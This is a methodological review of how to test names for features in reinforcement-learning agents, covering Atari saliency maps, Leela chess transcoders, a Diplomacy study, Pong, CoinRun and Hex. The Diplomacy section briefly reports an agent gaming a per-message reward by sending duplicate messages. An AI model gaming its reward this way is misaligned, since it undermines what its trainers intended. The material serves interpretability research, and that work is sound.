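In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a good tactic is to open a tunnel so that the ball gets behind the wall. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should be bright wherever it is. But the tunnel became less salient when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left, and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle didn't produce a mirrored map either. The evidence consists of maps and curves,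 with no single number for the size of the effect. These results count against "tunnel" as a general name, but a narrower one, such as "tunnel where this agent usually digs", could still be right.

The claim about Amidar, a maze game with enemies, was that the agent might use the displayed score to keep its place on a memorised route, since the score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues tested this by resetting the displayed score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with random numbers, holding it constant, or making it count down from 3,000. They averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps. Play got worse to differing degrees, usually because the agent died early, while the salience of the score hardly changed. For one type of saliency map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in salience was between 0.04 and 0.27. They call all but one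 of these correlations insignificant, although their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The correlations are weak in any case, and the p-values mean little because successive steps are not independent. The claim was partly right, since the agent did depend on the score, but the saliency map couldn't show how the agent used it.

The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, because the agent has learned to avoid them. The researchers measured each enemy's distance and salience over 1,000 frames of normal play, and then moved enemies nearer or farther away. The table gives the correlations between distance and salience for two types of map. Object maps are made by hiding a whole object, and perturbation maps by blurring a small area. A negative number means nearer enemies are more salient.

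| Enemy | Object map: normal play | Object map: enemy moved | Perturbation map: normal play | Perturbation map: enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

The −0.30 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.03, since a correlation of −0.30 over 1,000 frames would have a p-value far below the reported 0.35. Atrey and colleagues conclude that distance and salience are essentially unrelated in every type of map. Their perturbation maps don't fit that conclusion, because all five enemies show a modest correlation in normal play. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation shrank for enemy 1 and was no longer significant for the other four, for which they had fewer frames. This strengthens the case for experiments,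 because anyone who only watched the agent play would have found a real correlation and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

None of this is direct evidence against features, because a saliency map measures how the output depends on parts of the screen, whereas a feature is a quantity inside the network. But people who interpret features go from a few striking examples to a story about the agent in the same way. The same remedy applies, and it is easier to use with features because a feature has a value in every state, so a name can predict exactly when the feature fires. For features, the fixed form becomes two separate claims: "this feature fires when rule R is true of the state, and otherwise stays off", and "removing it changes behaviour B". A researcher who has tested only the rule should not choose a name like "aims at tunnels".

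### Names turned into rules: the Leela transcoder study

Lin and colleagues tested feature names in a 15-layer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search. For each layer, they trained a transcoder for the MLP and a similar sparse module for the attention, which moves information between squares. Each module has 16,384 features, 30 of which are active on any one square, so a feature fires on particular squares rather than on the position as a whole.

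The researchers named features by looking at the squares with the highest activations, then ran two kinds of test. In one, three players with chess ratings above 2100, 2000 and 1000 scored features and single neurons for consistency. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 out of 5, attention features 3.73 and single neurons 2.05. Attention features might have scored higher if the players had also seen which squares contributed to each firing, but the researchers hid this to keep the comparison blind. The gap between transcoder features and neurons is large, but the ratings show only that people saw a pattern, and people also saw patterns in random directions in BERT. Including random directions in the players' task would have provided a useful baseline.

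The other test is much more informative. For 21 features, Lin and colleagues turned each name into a rule about squares and measured its precision and recall. They counted a feature as firing on a square if its activation there exceeded 10% of its maximum. The table shows eight of these features, with scores in per cent.

| Name | Rule for the square | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | An opponent's knight stands there | 100 | 100 |
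| Capture by own pawn | An own pawn can capture a piece there | 97.0 | 86.6 |
| Target square | The network's preferred move ends there | 99.2 | 78.7 |
| Source square | The network's preferred move starts there | 88.0 | 1.7 |
| High value | Any square, if the network's value exceeds 0.8 | 89.9 | 41.6 |
| Queen exchange | The queens can be exchanged there | 74.6 | 49.5 |
| Opponent's mate threat | The opponent's queen threatens mate in one there | 67.0 | 10.0 |
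| Checkmate by own queen or rook | An own queen or rook can give check there | 64.5 | 75.2 |

The four lowest precisions in the study's list, from 64.5% to 74.0%, all belong to tactical features, although the study emphasises its high precision for rare tactical patterns. These are still good scores for rare patterns, since a feature that fired at random would score far lower. The feature in the last row is named for checkmate, but its rule only requires check. Every checkmate is also a check, so the feature's precision for checkmate can't exceed 64.5% and may be much lower.

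Each position has exactly one square where the preferred move starts and one where it ends, so each label is true of one square in 64, or 1.6%. The source-square and target-square features both have a precision more than fifty times that rate. The target-square feature fires on almost four in five target squares and almost nowhere else, so its name describes it well. The source-square feature fires on only about one source square in 59. Its name is true of most of its firings but much too broad, because something else must determine which source squares turn it on.

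Even the target-square feature is weak evidence about how Leela chooses a move, because it matches an action label in the last layer, just before the policy head scores each move from its source and target squares.

Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which the transcoder divides one concept among several narrower features. For example, one feature might mark the source square of castling moves and another the source square of pawn captures. Together, about 59 features as selective as this one could cover all the source squares. In a related effect called absorption, a general feature stays off when a more specific one fires.

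Splitting is a plausible explanation here, but researchers could use it to excuse any low recall unless they propose a narrower rule and test it. If the source-square feature marks castling, the rule "the preferred move is castling and starts here" should keep precision near 88% and raise recall to nearly 100% on new positions. Other features should also cover the remaining source squares. The study reports neither check for this feature.

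### A missed mate in one

A rule tests when a feature fires. To test what it does, Lin and colleagues used steering. If a is the feature's activation and W its direction, they replaced the network's activations h with

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,(a\,W)$$

and let the network finish its computation. Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution, and −2 subtracts it twice.

In their main example, White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. This network solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, but here it gave a higher probability to a pawn capture on g7. The researchers removed a first-layer feature named "own pawn" at g2, where White has a pawn that seems to have nothing to do with the mate. For comparison, they also took the pawn itself off the board. The table gives the network's probability for each move, in per cent.

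| Move | Original position | Feature removed at g2 | Pawn removed from g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8 | 90.6 | 91.7 |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Removing the feature has almost exactly the same effect as removing the pawn. This strongly supports the name, at least on this square, because editing the board doesn't involve the transcoder.

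The explanation of why the pawn matters is much weaker. Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn makes the queen and king look well defended, which biases the network towards cautious moves. They call this "strategic complacency". Removing the pawn feature weakened a queen-exchange feature on h3 by 37%. But subtracting that exchange feature directly, at double strength, raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 for removing the pawn feature. Copying a feature for rook and queen threats from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points, compared with almost 35 for removing the pawn feature. These steps account for a small part of the effect, so the study's claim that they "establish a causal chain" is too strong. "Complacency" also has the same fault as the "misunderstood" diver, since it isn't clear what the network would do differently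 if it weren't complacent.

### Is a rule written afterwards an independent test?

The researchers in the Leela study wrote their rules after looking at the features, so the rules are only partly independent tests. A person naming a feature sees a few of its strongest firings. The rule is then tested on up to 1,000 firings, most of them new to that person and some at little more than a tenth of the maximum. Rules can clearly fail this test, since the results include precisions of 65%. Adjusting the wording to fit the same firings would probably do limited harm, because a precision of 88% measured on 1,000 separate firings has a margin of error of only about two points.

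The choice of features is a bigger problem. The 21 features with rules come from about 490,000, and Lin and colleagues call the list non-exhaustive without reporting how many other features they tried to name. The list is good evidence that some features in Leela match human rules closely, but it can't show what share of them do. To estimate that share, a researcher would have to draw features at random, as Monroe and colleagues more or less did, and report every rule's score, including the failures.

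Ahmed and colleagues avoid most of these problems by fixing their list of concepts before examining any activations. A program then considers every pair of a concept c and a firing level τ for feature i. It keeps the set A_i of pairs for which precision, recall and the number of firings all reach a minimum, and picks the pair with the highest recall R_i:

$$\nu(i)=\underset{(c,\tau)\,\in\,A_i}{\arg\max}\; R_i(c,\tau).$$

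The name ν(i) and its level must then meet the same minimums on held-out episodes, and no single episode may supply too many of the firings. This procedure prevents anyone from adjusting a name to fit a feature, but a feature for something outside the list never gets a name. A reasonable compromise is to look at features for ideas, add them to the list as rules, and score the whole list on games that nobody has examined.

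### Names written by language models: the Diplomacy study

Nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of features by hand, so researchers often use language models to name them. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how useful such names are. Their agent was the language model Qwen3, trained by reinforcement learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and betray each other. The features came from a sparse autoencoder for a different language model, Gemma 3, which was run on transcripts of the agent's games. A feature named "Napoleon" therefore shows that the transcript mentions Napoleon, not that the agent has an internal feature for him.

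The researchers looked for features whose activity changed during training. A language model described each feature from examples and then grouped similar ones, which produced hypotheses such as "increases with training: dividing the map into spheres of influence". For comparison, a language model also wrote hypotheses from summaries of the games, without using features.

In an automated test, three language models saw two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and had to pick the later one, both with and without a hypothesis as a hint. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved their accuracy. The pass rate was 90% for hypotheses from groups of features, 45% for those from single features and 21% for those from summaries.

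The 90% is less impressive because of how the excerpts were chosen. If a hypothesis described an increase, the late excerpt came from the strongest activations of the features behind it, while the early excerpt was random. A judge told that the agent mentions Napoleon more as training goes on only has to pick the excerpt that mentions him, and would be right even if the agent mentioned him equally often throughout training. The test therefore mostly measures whether a judge can recognise what the hypothesis describes. Yan and colleagues also drew both excerpts at random and found similar average gains of 7 to 8 percentage points, but they give no separate figure for the groups.

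Three experts who had helped build the training system then judged whether each hypothesis was helpful and whether it was clear. In another study, 32 volunteers tried to pick the later of two excerpts, with and without a hypothesis. The volunteers' accuracies below are simple averages of the published figures for each hypothesis.

| Source of hypotheses | Experts: helpful | Experts: clear | Passed automated test | Volunteers' accuracy with the hypothesis |
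|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of features | 85% | 83% | 90% | 57% |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 45% | not tested |
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 21% | 32% |

Without a hypothesis, the volunteers were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. The hypotheses from summaries impressed the experts most, but five of the six that volunteers tried made them less accurate. Of the 12 hypotheses from groups of features, seven raised accuracy and five lowered it. "Spheres of influence" raised accuracy by 52 points, while a hypothesis about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28. Average accuracy across all 18 hypotheses was 48%, the same as without one.

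The figures for individual hypotheses are rough because the volunteers gave only 277 answers, about 8 to 15 for each hypothesis. All the gains and losses are relative to the same overall 48%, so a hypothesis tested on difficult excerpts would look harmful. A true hypothesis can also mislead people when the excerpts are too short. For example, several of the pairs for the foreign-language hypothesis contained no foreign language. The study is good evidence that experts can't tell from reading the names which ones will help, but it isn't reliable evidence of which ones do harm.

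A simple rule worked better in one case. The agent earned a small reward for each message it sent, and one feature suggested that it had started sending duplicates. Another suggested that it was also duplicating its diary entries, which earned no reward. Yan and colleagues checked for both kinds of duplicate with a text-pattern search, which doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the feature.

### A procedure for testing a name

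The researcher first writes the name as a rule that a program can apply, including the activation level that counts as firing. For the CoinRun feature, the rule might be "the activation exceeds 10% of its maximum exactly when a buzzsaw is within two squares to the right of the character at the same height". The rule should be complete before anyone opens the test data. If the short name and the rule differ in meaning, as "check" and "checkmate" do, the name has to change.

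Next, the rule has to predict firings, including weak ones, in episodes that weren't used to name the feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a good scheme for language models. It bases the description on up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the non-zero activations. It then tests the description on separate articles, using up to 50 firings spread over the four quarters, 50 random cases in which the feature is off, and up to 50 harder negatives, in which the feature is off but one with a similar direction fires. In a game, the researcher should report precision separately for each quarter. The invented buzzsaw feature would score 0.95, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.15 from the strongest quarter to the weakest, which shows that the name fits only the strong firings.

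The researcher then builds counterexamples in both directions, as Ma and colleagues did with text. Some are matched negatives, with only the buzzsaw removed. Others keep the buzzsaw but change its surroundings, such as the background. The most useful edits are those for which competing names make different predictions:

| Edited frame | "Buzzsaw ahead" | "Obstacle ahead" | "About to jump" |
|---|---|---|---|
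| A box replaces the buzzsaw | off | on | on |
| A gap replaces the buzzsaw | off | off | on |
| The buzzsaw stays, but the character is already in the air | on | on | off |

Finally, a second person who has never seen the feature should score the name blind. They get the name and a shuffled set of frames, some with the feature on and some with it off, and mark the frames where they expect the feature to be on. This is essential for names that no program can check, such as "the king is unsafe". It is also useful for precise rules, because most readers will remember only the short name. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does the same with two language models, each testing the other's descriptions.

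For some of the sets, the researcher should give the scorer the name of a different feature without telling them. If the scorer does just as well with the wrong name, the real name is too vague to be useful. If the name fails any of these tests, the researcher can revise it, but should test the revised name on new episodes because the old ones were used to write it.

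## Measuring how well a concept or feature predicts the action

A researcher who can predict every firing of a feature from its name may still not know whether the feature is related to the agent's actions. The easiest way to start finding out is to count how often the agent takes an action when the feature is on and when it is off, which requires no changes to the network or the game. But a feature can accompany an action without affecting it, so the counts need baselines. In some games, two explanations agree so closely that data from ordinary play can hardly distinguish them.

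### Feature–action correlation

The feature–action correlation is the difference between two rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{action}\mid\text{feature on})-P(\text{action}\mid\text{feature off}).$$

Suppose an agent in a platform game makes 1,000 decisions, and a feature named "enemy near" fires in 200 of them. The agent jumps in 160 of those 200 decisions (80%) and in 80 of the other 800 (10%), so the difference in jump rates, Δ, is 0.70.

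Δ takes no account of how often the feature fires. Another feature might fire only 10 times, with a jump every time, while the agent makes its other 230 jumps in the remaining 990 decisions. Its Δ is 0.77, which is higher, but it accounts for only 10 of the 240 jumps. The phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables, corrects for this:

$$\phi=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}.$$

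Here n₁₁ is the number of decisions with the feature on and a jump, n₁₀ the number with the feature on and no jump, n₀₁ the number with the feature off and a jump, and n₀₀ the number with neither. For "enemy near",

$$\phi=\frac{160\times720-40\times80}{\sqrt{200\times800\times240\times760}}\approx0.66.$$

The rare feature has a φ of only 0.18. Both numbers are worth reporting because Δ describes what to expect when the feature fires, while φ measures how closely the feature and the action are associated overall.

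When an agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities, as many do, averaging the probability of jumping is better than counting jumps because it removes the sampling noise. The researcher also has to decide how long after the feature fires to look for the action, since a feature might fire three steps before the jump. Trying many delays and keeping the best one inflates the score, so the researcher should choose the delay on one set of episodes and compute the score on another.

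### What the feature has to add

If an agent jumps in 24% of its decisions, always guessing "no jump" is right 76% of the time. Guessing "jump" exactly when the "enemy near" feature is on is right 88% of the time, so the feature adds 12 percentage points of accuracy.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) includes an extreme example of why this baseline matters. The researchers fitted simple models to predict agents' actions from 16 unnamed features that a network computes from the screen. One agent for the maze game Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded decisions. A model can predict that agent's actions perfectly with any features or none, and the researchers rightly treat the case as uninformative.

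A more demanding baseline is what someone could predict from the state labels. The researcher fits one model that predicts the action a from the state labels c, and another that also sees the feature f. Both then predict the actions in N decisions from new episodes:

$$G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{p(a_n\mid c_n,f_n)}{p(a_n\mid c_n)}.$$

G is the average gain in bits per decision, and it is positive if the feature helped the model assign higher probabilities to the agent's actions. When the baseline uses only the agent's usual action frequencies, "enemy near" reduces uncertainty about jumping from 0.80 bits to 0.52, a gain of 0.28. G can also detect effects that accuracy misses. If a feature raises the chance of a jump from 10% to 40%, "no jump" is still the best guess, so accuracy doesn't change.

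The baseline should leave out the feature's own label and keep the others. If "enemy near" is a perfect name, the feature and the label agree in every state, so the feature can't improve a prediction that already includes the label, even if the agent uses the feature to choose its actions. Putting the label back gives another test of the name. If the feature still improves the prediction, it must contain something that the name leaves out, or the label must contain errors.

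The baseline should include at least the decision-relevant labels, which Raman and colleagues define as those that separate states that require different actions. Leaving one out can make an irrelevant feature look important.

### A correlation with the wrong explanation

Suppose the agent in the invented game jumps whenever a pit is ahead and at no other time. The levels often have enemies beside the pits, so the "enemy near" feature tends to be on when the agent jumps.

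| Situation | Decisions | Jumps | Jump rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pit ahead, feature on | 160 | 160 | 100% |
| Pit ahead, feature off | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| No pit, feature on | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| No pit, feature off | 720 | 0 | 0% |

The correlation disappears when the researcher looks separately at cases with and without a pit. Δ is zero in both groups, and the feature adds no predictive power to a model that already includes the pit label. φ is undefined within each group, because the agent always does the same thing there and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Removing the feature would change nothing, since the agent would still jump at the same 240 pits. The overall φ of 0.66 would still hold up on any number of new levels with the same design, so a larger sample would not prevent this mistake.

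Holding pits fixed works only if the pit label is accurate. Suppose the label is wrong in a random 10% of decisions. Among decisions labeled "pit", the agent now jumps in 97% of those with the feature on and 50% of those with it off. Among decisions labeled "no pit", the rates are 31% and 1%. The feature seems to matter in both groups even though it has no effect. Raman and colleagues describe the problem more generally. If a label is right with probability δ and its errors are independent, two states that differ in the labeled property get different labels with probability δ² + (1 − δ)², which is only 0.82 for a label that is 90% accurate. The problem is serious for labels that come from commentary or other probes, and smaller for labels that come straight from the game program.

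### Action prediction in recent studies

Several recent studies make part of this comparison. The Game of Hidden Rules agent is well suited to it, because the autoencoder's training included a linear map from features to the agent's action scores. Tan and colleagues report how well the features match labels on held-out decisions, but not how often the map picks the agent's action. The baseline would also be hard to beat, because the chosen object's shape and the response to any earlier move are enough to predict most of a good agent's bucket choices.

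Qian and colleagues report how often their models choose the same action as the agent in LunarLander, where the agent fires engines to land a module. The models use eight physical quantities, such as height and falling speed, so these models amount to a state-label baseline. For one agent, a decision tree picked the agent's action in 78.0% of states and a logistic regression in 73.0%. But when the models played the game themselves, the tree earned 45.6% of the agent's reward and the regression earned 198.4%. Qian and colleagues therefore treat reward as the primary measure. Reward is a sensible measure for building a replacement but not for explaining the agent, since a model that earns twice the agent's reward is not playing the way the agent does.

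The best recent evidence that labelled features predict actions comes from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected by hand all 96 channels of a trained agent's memory, each a grid with one number for every square of the level. They labelled 20 channels as the future path of a box in a particular direction, 10 as the agent's own future path and 8 as its next action. They could find no pattern in another 21.

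Each channel is scored on how well it predicts moves at different distances into the future. The score is the chance that the channel is more active in a true case than in a false one. The next-action channels score close to 100%, but only for the next move. The short-term path channels score well for up to 10 steps, and the long-term ones score well from 10 steps to the end of the episode.

The near-perfect score is the least informative of these results, because it belongs to channels that match an action label just before the network outputs the action, when some part of the network has to encode it. Predicting a move more than 10 steps ahead is much more informative, though the layout of the level narrows the options. For example, a box against a wall can only slide along it. A fair baseline would predict the moves from the layout alone. Bush and colleagues fitted probes to a similar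 agent, and these did far better than probes on the raw observation, which suggests that the channels would beat a simple version of this baseline.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether their direction labels were more detailed than what the network represents. They replaced labels for the direction from which the agent will step onto a square with simpler labels for whether it will step there at all, and scores rose only slightly. If the network represented only the squares on the route, the simpler labels should have been much easier to predict, so the network probably represents the directions too.

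### Pong: two cues that almost always agree

In Atari's Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The game controls the opponent's paddle by making it follow the ball with a small delay. An agent can therefore work out roughly where the ball is from the opponent's paddle, without looking at the ball.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues built agents whose decisions people can read (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). Each agent starts from a list of objects and computes named relations between them, such as distances. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree. They found that in Pong, the tree chose a move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

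To see how closely the two cues agree, the researchers let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle every 10 frames. Their heights had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. In normal Pong, the readable agents had averaged 17.2 points and ordinary deep agents 16.4, compared with 14.6 for a human and −20.7 for random play. With the opponent hidden, both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed this problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that plays properly. New agents trained without the opponent in the list of objects played well whether or not it was visible.

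Holding a label fixed has limited use in Pong, where the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.996. In a linear model, the ball's height accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the paddle's height, so only the remaining 0.8% can be used to tell which of the two the agent follows. A feature for "the opponent's paddle is above mine" and one for "the ball is above my paddle" would have nearly the same Δ and φ with moving up. A researcher who looked only at normal play could easily choose the wrong name, whereas changing the game separates the two cues at once.

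Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test, because it also produces screens the agent never saw in training, and a network can fail on unfamiliar screens for many reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller change, which Delfosse and colleagues also used. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's height in the game's memory with its previous value, so the opponent stays visible but stands still. This makes the game no harder for a player who follows the ball, yet the agents still did worse.

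Blüml and colleagues applied the same idea to other Atari games, mostly making them easier, for example by stopping the cars in a game about crossing a road. They compared agents with about 130 people on 15 games. People did better on 13 of the changed games and worse on two. IMPALA, the most robust deep agent, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them.

The paper concludes that such agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The results show that the agents depend on something that changed, and when the game got easier, difficulty can't explain the drop in score. But the drop doesn't identify the shortcut. The evidence for Pong is stronger because the decision tree had pointed to the opponent's paddle before anyone hid it. The comparison with people is also slightly unfair, since they always played the changed game last and may have improved through practice.

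### CoinRun with a moved coin

The CoinRun agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* usually ran past a moved coin to the end of the level. An agent that runs right will still pick up many coins by accident, so the number of coins it collects needs a baseline too. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. This difference is small and could come from the trained agent being better at staying alive, rather than from looking for coins. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar baseline, the rate at which an agent would run into an invisible coin. Its agents missed the coin slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so it would be slightly too strong to say they ignored it completely.

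The result depends heavily on the training levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original finding and reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. So a label that fits the features of one CoinRun agent may be wrong for another agent trained on almost the same levels.

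Moving the coin rules out "go to the coin" but leaves at least two other descriptions, "move right" and "go to the wall at the end". To separate these, the researchers who first moved the coin also made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which supports "move right". But in a typical episode, the value output peaked just before the wall and fell once the agent had passed through. Across 950 images, the value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. A feature for the end wall could therefore predict the value very well but predict the action poorly.

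The same team also looked for a coin feature inside the network. An earlier analysis of a CoinRun agent on ordinary levels had found a feature that clearly detected coins and appeared to raise the value. When the team repeated that analysis on levels where the coin had been moved, the coin mostly stopped contributing to the value, and coins appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team considered the results somewhat inconclusive, and there are several objections to concluding from them that the agent had never had a real coin feature.

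The new levels differed from the training levels in more than the position of the coin. The agent had trained on the original CoinRun, and the new levels came from a later version without the squares that show the character's speed. The team also used the new levels to select which features to examine, so the agent could still have had a coin feature that wasn't selected. If the coin does contribute less to the value, the coin feature might fire less when the coin is in an unusual place, or it might fire as usual but have less influence on the value.

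The team also judged the features partly by their strongest examples, which can be misleading. In the earlier analysis, one feature's top examples all contained buzzsaws, but the feature often fired on platforms without them. A better experiment would choose the coin feature using ordinary levels, then test that same feature on pairs of levels that differ only in the coin's position. It would measure separately how strongly the feature fires and how much it affects the value and the policy.

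### Hex: positions where only the concept wins

In their 2022 study of Hex, Lovering and colleagues built positions that the agent could win only by using a particular concept, rather than waiting for the concept to come up in play. They compared the agent's results with those of probes for the same concept.

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between their own two sides of the board. The study covers nine concepts that guides teach to human players. The simplest is the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces are separated by two empty cells that each touch both pieces. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

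| Concept | What it means |
|---|---|
| Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | The player can connect these pieces whatever the opponent does |
| Edge template | The player can connect a piece to the side of the board whatever the opponent does |
| Ladder bottleneck | The defender can keep blocking an attack that runs along the edge |
| Ladder escape | A piece further along lets the attacker break through |
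| Dead cell | Filling the cell can't affect the result |
| Captured cell | One player effectively owns the cell already |

The agent was an AlphaZero-style program for 9-by-9 boards, with an eight-layer network and a small search. Lovering and colleagues examined 21 checkpoints from its training. For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards, using about 2,000 to fit linear probes to every layer and 500 to test them. As a control, they repeated this after shuffling every board's cells in the same way, which keeps the information but removes the patterns.

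They also built 100 test boards for each concept. To test the bridge, they placed one at random and connected it to both of the player's sides, so that only the bridge was unfinished. They gave the opponent a chain broken only by the bridge, and added a few random pieces to make the position legal. The opponent then took one of the bridge's two cells. The agent won if it took the other and lost if it played anywhere else. For dead and captured cells, the agent passed the test if it left the cell empty for the rest of the game.

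The positions have to be this strict because AlphaZero's training doesn't reward quick wins. From one winning position, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. An agent that ignores a bridge when it has other ways to win may still be able to use one. Lovering and colleagues confirmed that pass rates were lower when the opponent had no threat of its own.

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven of the connection and ladder concepts to win, but it still played pointless moves in 25% of the tests for the other two concepts, dead cells and captured cells. Probe selectivity was also lower for these two, so the probe results broadly matched the behaviour. This match is not very strong evidence, because only two of the nine concepts stand out. The agent may also have learned those two concepts and still failed the tests, since a wasted move does no harm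 when it is winning anyway.

The agent's test results began to improve about halfway through training, first for the full program with search and then for the policy network on its own. The probes generally started to improve later than the behaviour, although both levelled off near the end of training. The ladder concepts were an exception, because probes detected them easily from early on. Selectivity for these concepts was low, perhaps because ladders occur only along the edges and can take few forms.

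Lovering and colleagues conclude that search discovers the concepts and that the network then learns them by imitating the search. This is plausible, since the policy is trained to imitate the search. But a position where one move wins and all others lose is ideal for search, which can find the winning move by trying the alternatives, without any notion of a bridge, so the early passes may show only that search works.

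The later rise in the probes' accuracy is also hard to interpret. The study counts a 5% rise over the starting value as the first improvement, but pass rate and probe accuracy start from different levels and may rise at different speeds. If the policy does find the right moves before a linear probe can detect the pattern, the network must already have some useful information that the probe can't detect.

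The researchers point out another weakness in the tests. In every position for a connection or ladder concept, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so an agent could pass all of these tests with the single rule "interrupt the opponent's chain". Results differed between concepts, which suggests that the particular patterns matter, but the differences were small.

Lovering and colleagues also state that they ran no counterfactual study, so they did not show that failing to recognise a concept on a particular board leads the agent to misplay it. An easy first step would be to run the probes on the 100 test boards, at a checkpoint where the agent passes about half of them, and compute φ between "the probe detects the pattern" and "the agent passes". A value near zero would cast doubt on the link between the probe and the behaviour. A high value would support the link but wouldn't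 prove it, because a crowded board could make the pattern harder to detect and the right move harder to find, for unrelated reasons.

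## Changing a feature and watching what the agent does

In recorded games, a feature and an action can occur together just because something else causes both. An intervention rules this out because the researcher sets the feature's value directly. Unlike moving a coin or hiding a paddle, which changes what the agent sees, changing a feature alters only what the network computes from the screen. If the agent then acts differently, the edit caused the difference, though the part of the edit responsible may not be the one the researcher had in mind.

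### Planning the experiment

There are four common ways to change a feature. Ablation removes it. If the feature is a direction v and the activations are x, the edited activations are

$$x' = x-\frac{v\cdot x}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v,$$

which have nothing left along v. Steering strengthens or weakens the feature by adding a multiple of its direction, x′ = x + αv. Weight editing changes the next layer's weights so that they no longer respond to v, which makes the ablation permanent. Replacement gives the feature a value from elsewhere, such as the one it had in a different game state.

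Setting a sparse autoencoder feature to zero is reasonable because the feature is off most of the time. But a single unit in the network might stay near 5 in ordinary play, so setting it to zero would be as unusual as setting it to 10. Replacing it with its average, or with its value in another real state, disturbs the network less. To remove a sparse autoencoder feature, it's best to subtract its contribution from the network's original activations. Replacing those activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction would add reconstruction errors to the edit, which was a problem in the Sudoku study.

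The researcher should write down the expected change before making the edit. For a CoinRun feature named "buzzsaw ahead", the researcher might predict that ablation will cut the jump rate just before a buzzsaw from 90% to below 30% and leave jumps over boxes, gaps and enemies unchanged. Without the second part, the name would seem correct even if the agent had stopped jumping altogether.

Editing the activations along random directions shows how much of the change in behavior would come from any edit that changes the activations by the same amount. Ablating a random direction is a weak control because ordinary activations have a very small component along it, so the ablation removes almost nothing. A fairer control subtracts a random vector of the same length as the one the real ablation removed. Ablating other learned features that fire about as often is a stricter comparison, since a network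 is probably more sensitive to directions it uses than to random ones.

If editing the feature lowers the jump rate by 60 percentage points at buzzsaws and by 5 at boxes, while random edits lower both by about 5, the effect is large and specific to buzzsaws. If editing the feature instead lowered both rates by 60 points, the feature would matter for jumping, but its label would be wrong. The same run should also record the value output and the agent's performance on levels without buzzsaws, where the edit should have no effect.

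Editing a feature can affect single actions and whole games very differently, so readers need to see both effects measured. To measure the effect on single actions, the researcher runs the original and edited networks on the same recorded states and compares their action probabilities. In a whole game, the edited agent soon reaches states that the original never visits, so the score reflects both the direct effect of the edit and its later consequences. One bad push in Sokoban can make a level unsolvable, so a small change in the actions can ruin the score. By contrast, an agent that is winning easily can change many of its moves and still win.

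### Blinding a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws

A 2020 analysis of a CoinRun agent identified the coin feature that later researchers looked for on levels where the coin had been moved. The analysis also tested some of its labels by editing the network. The agent had five convolutional layers and no memory. After training for about 2 billion time steps, it failed about one level in 200.

The researchers looked for features that mattered to the value output. Let A(x) be the activations of one layer for screen x, and let F be the rest of the network, which turns them into the value. They computed

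$$A(x)\odot\int_0^1 \nabla F\bigl(\alpha A(x)\bigr)\,d\alpha,$$

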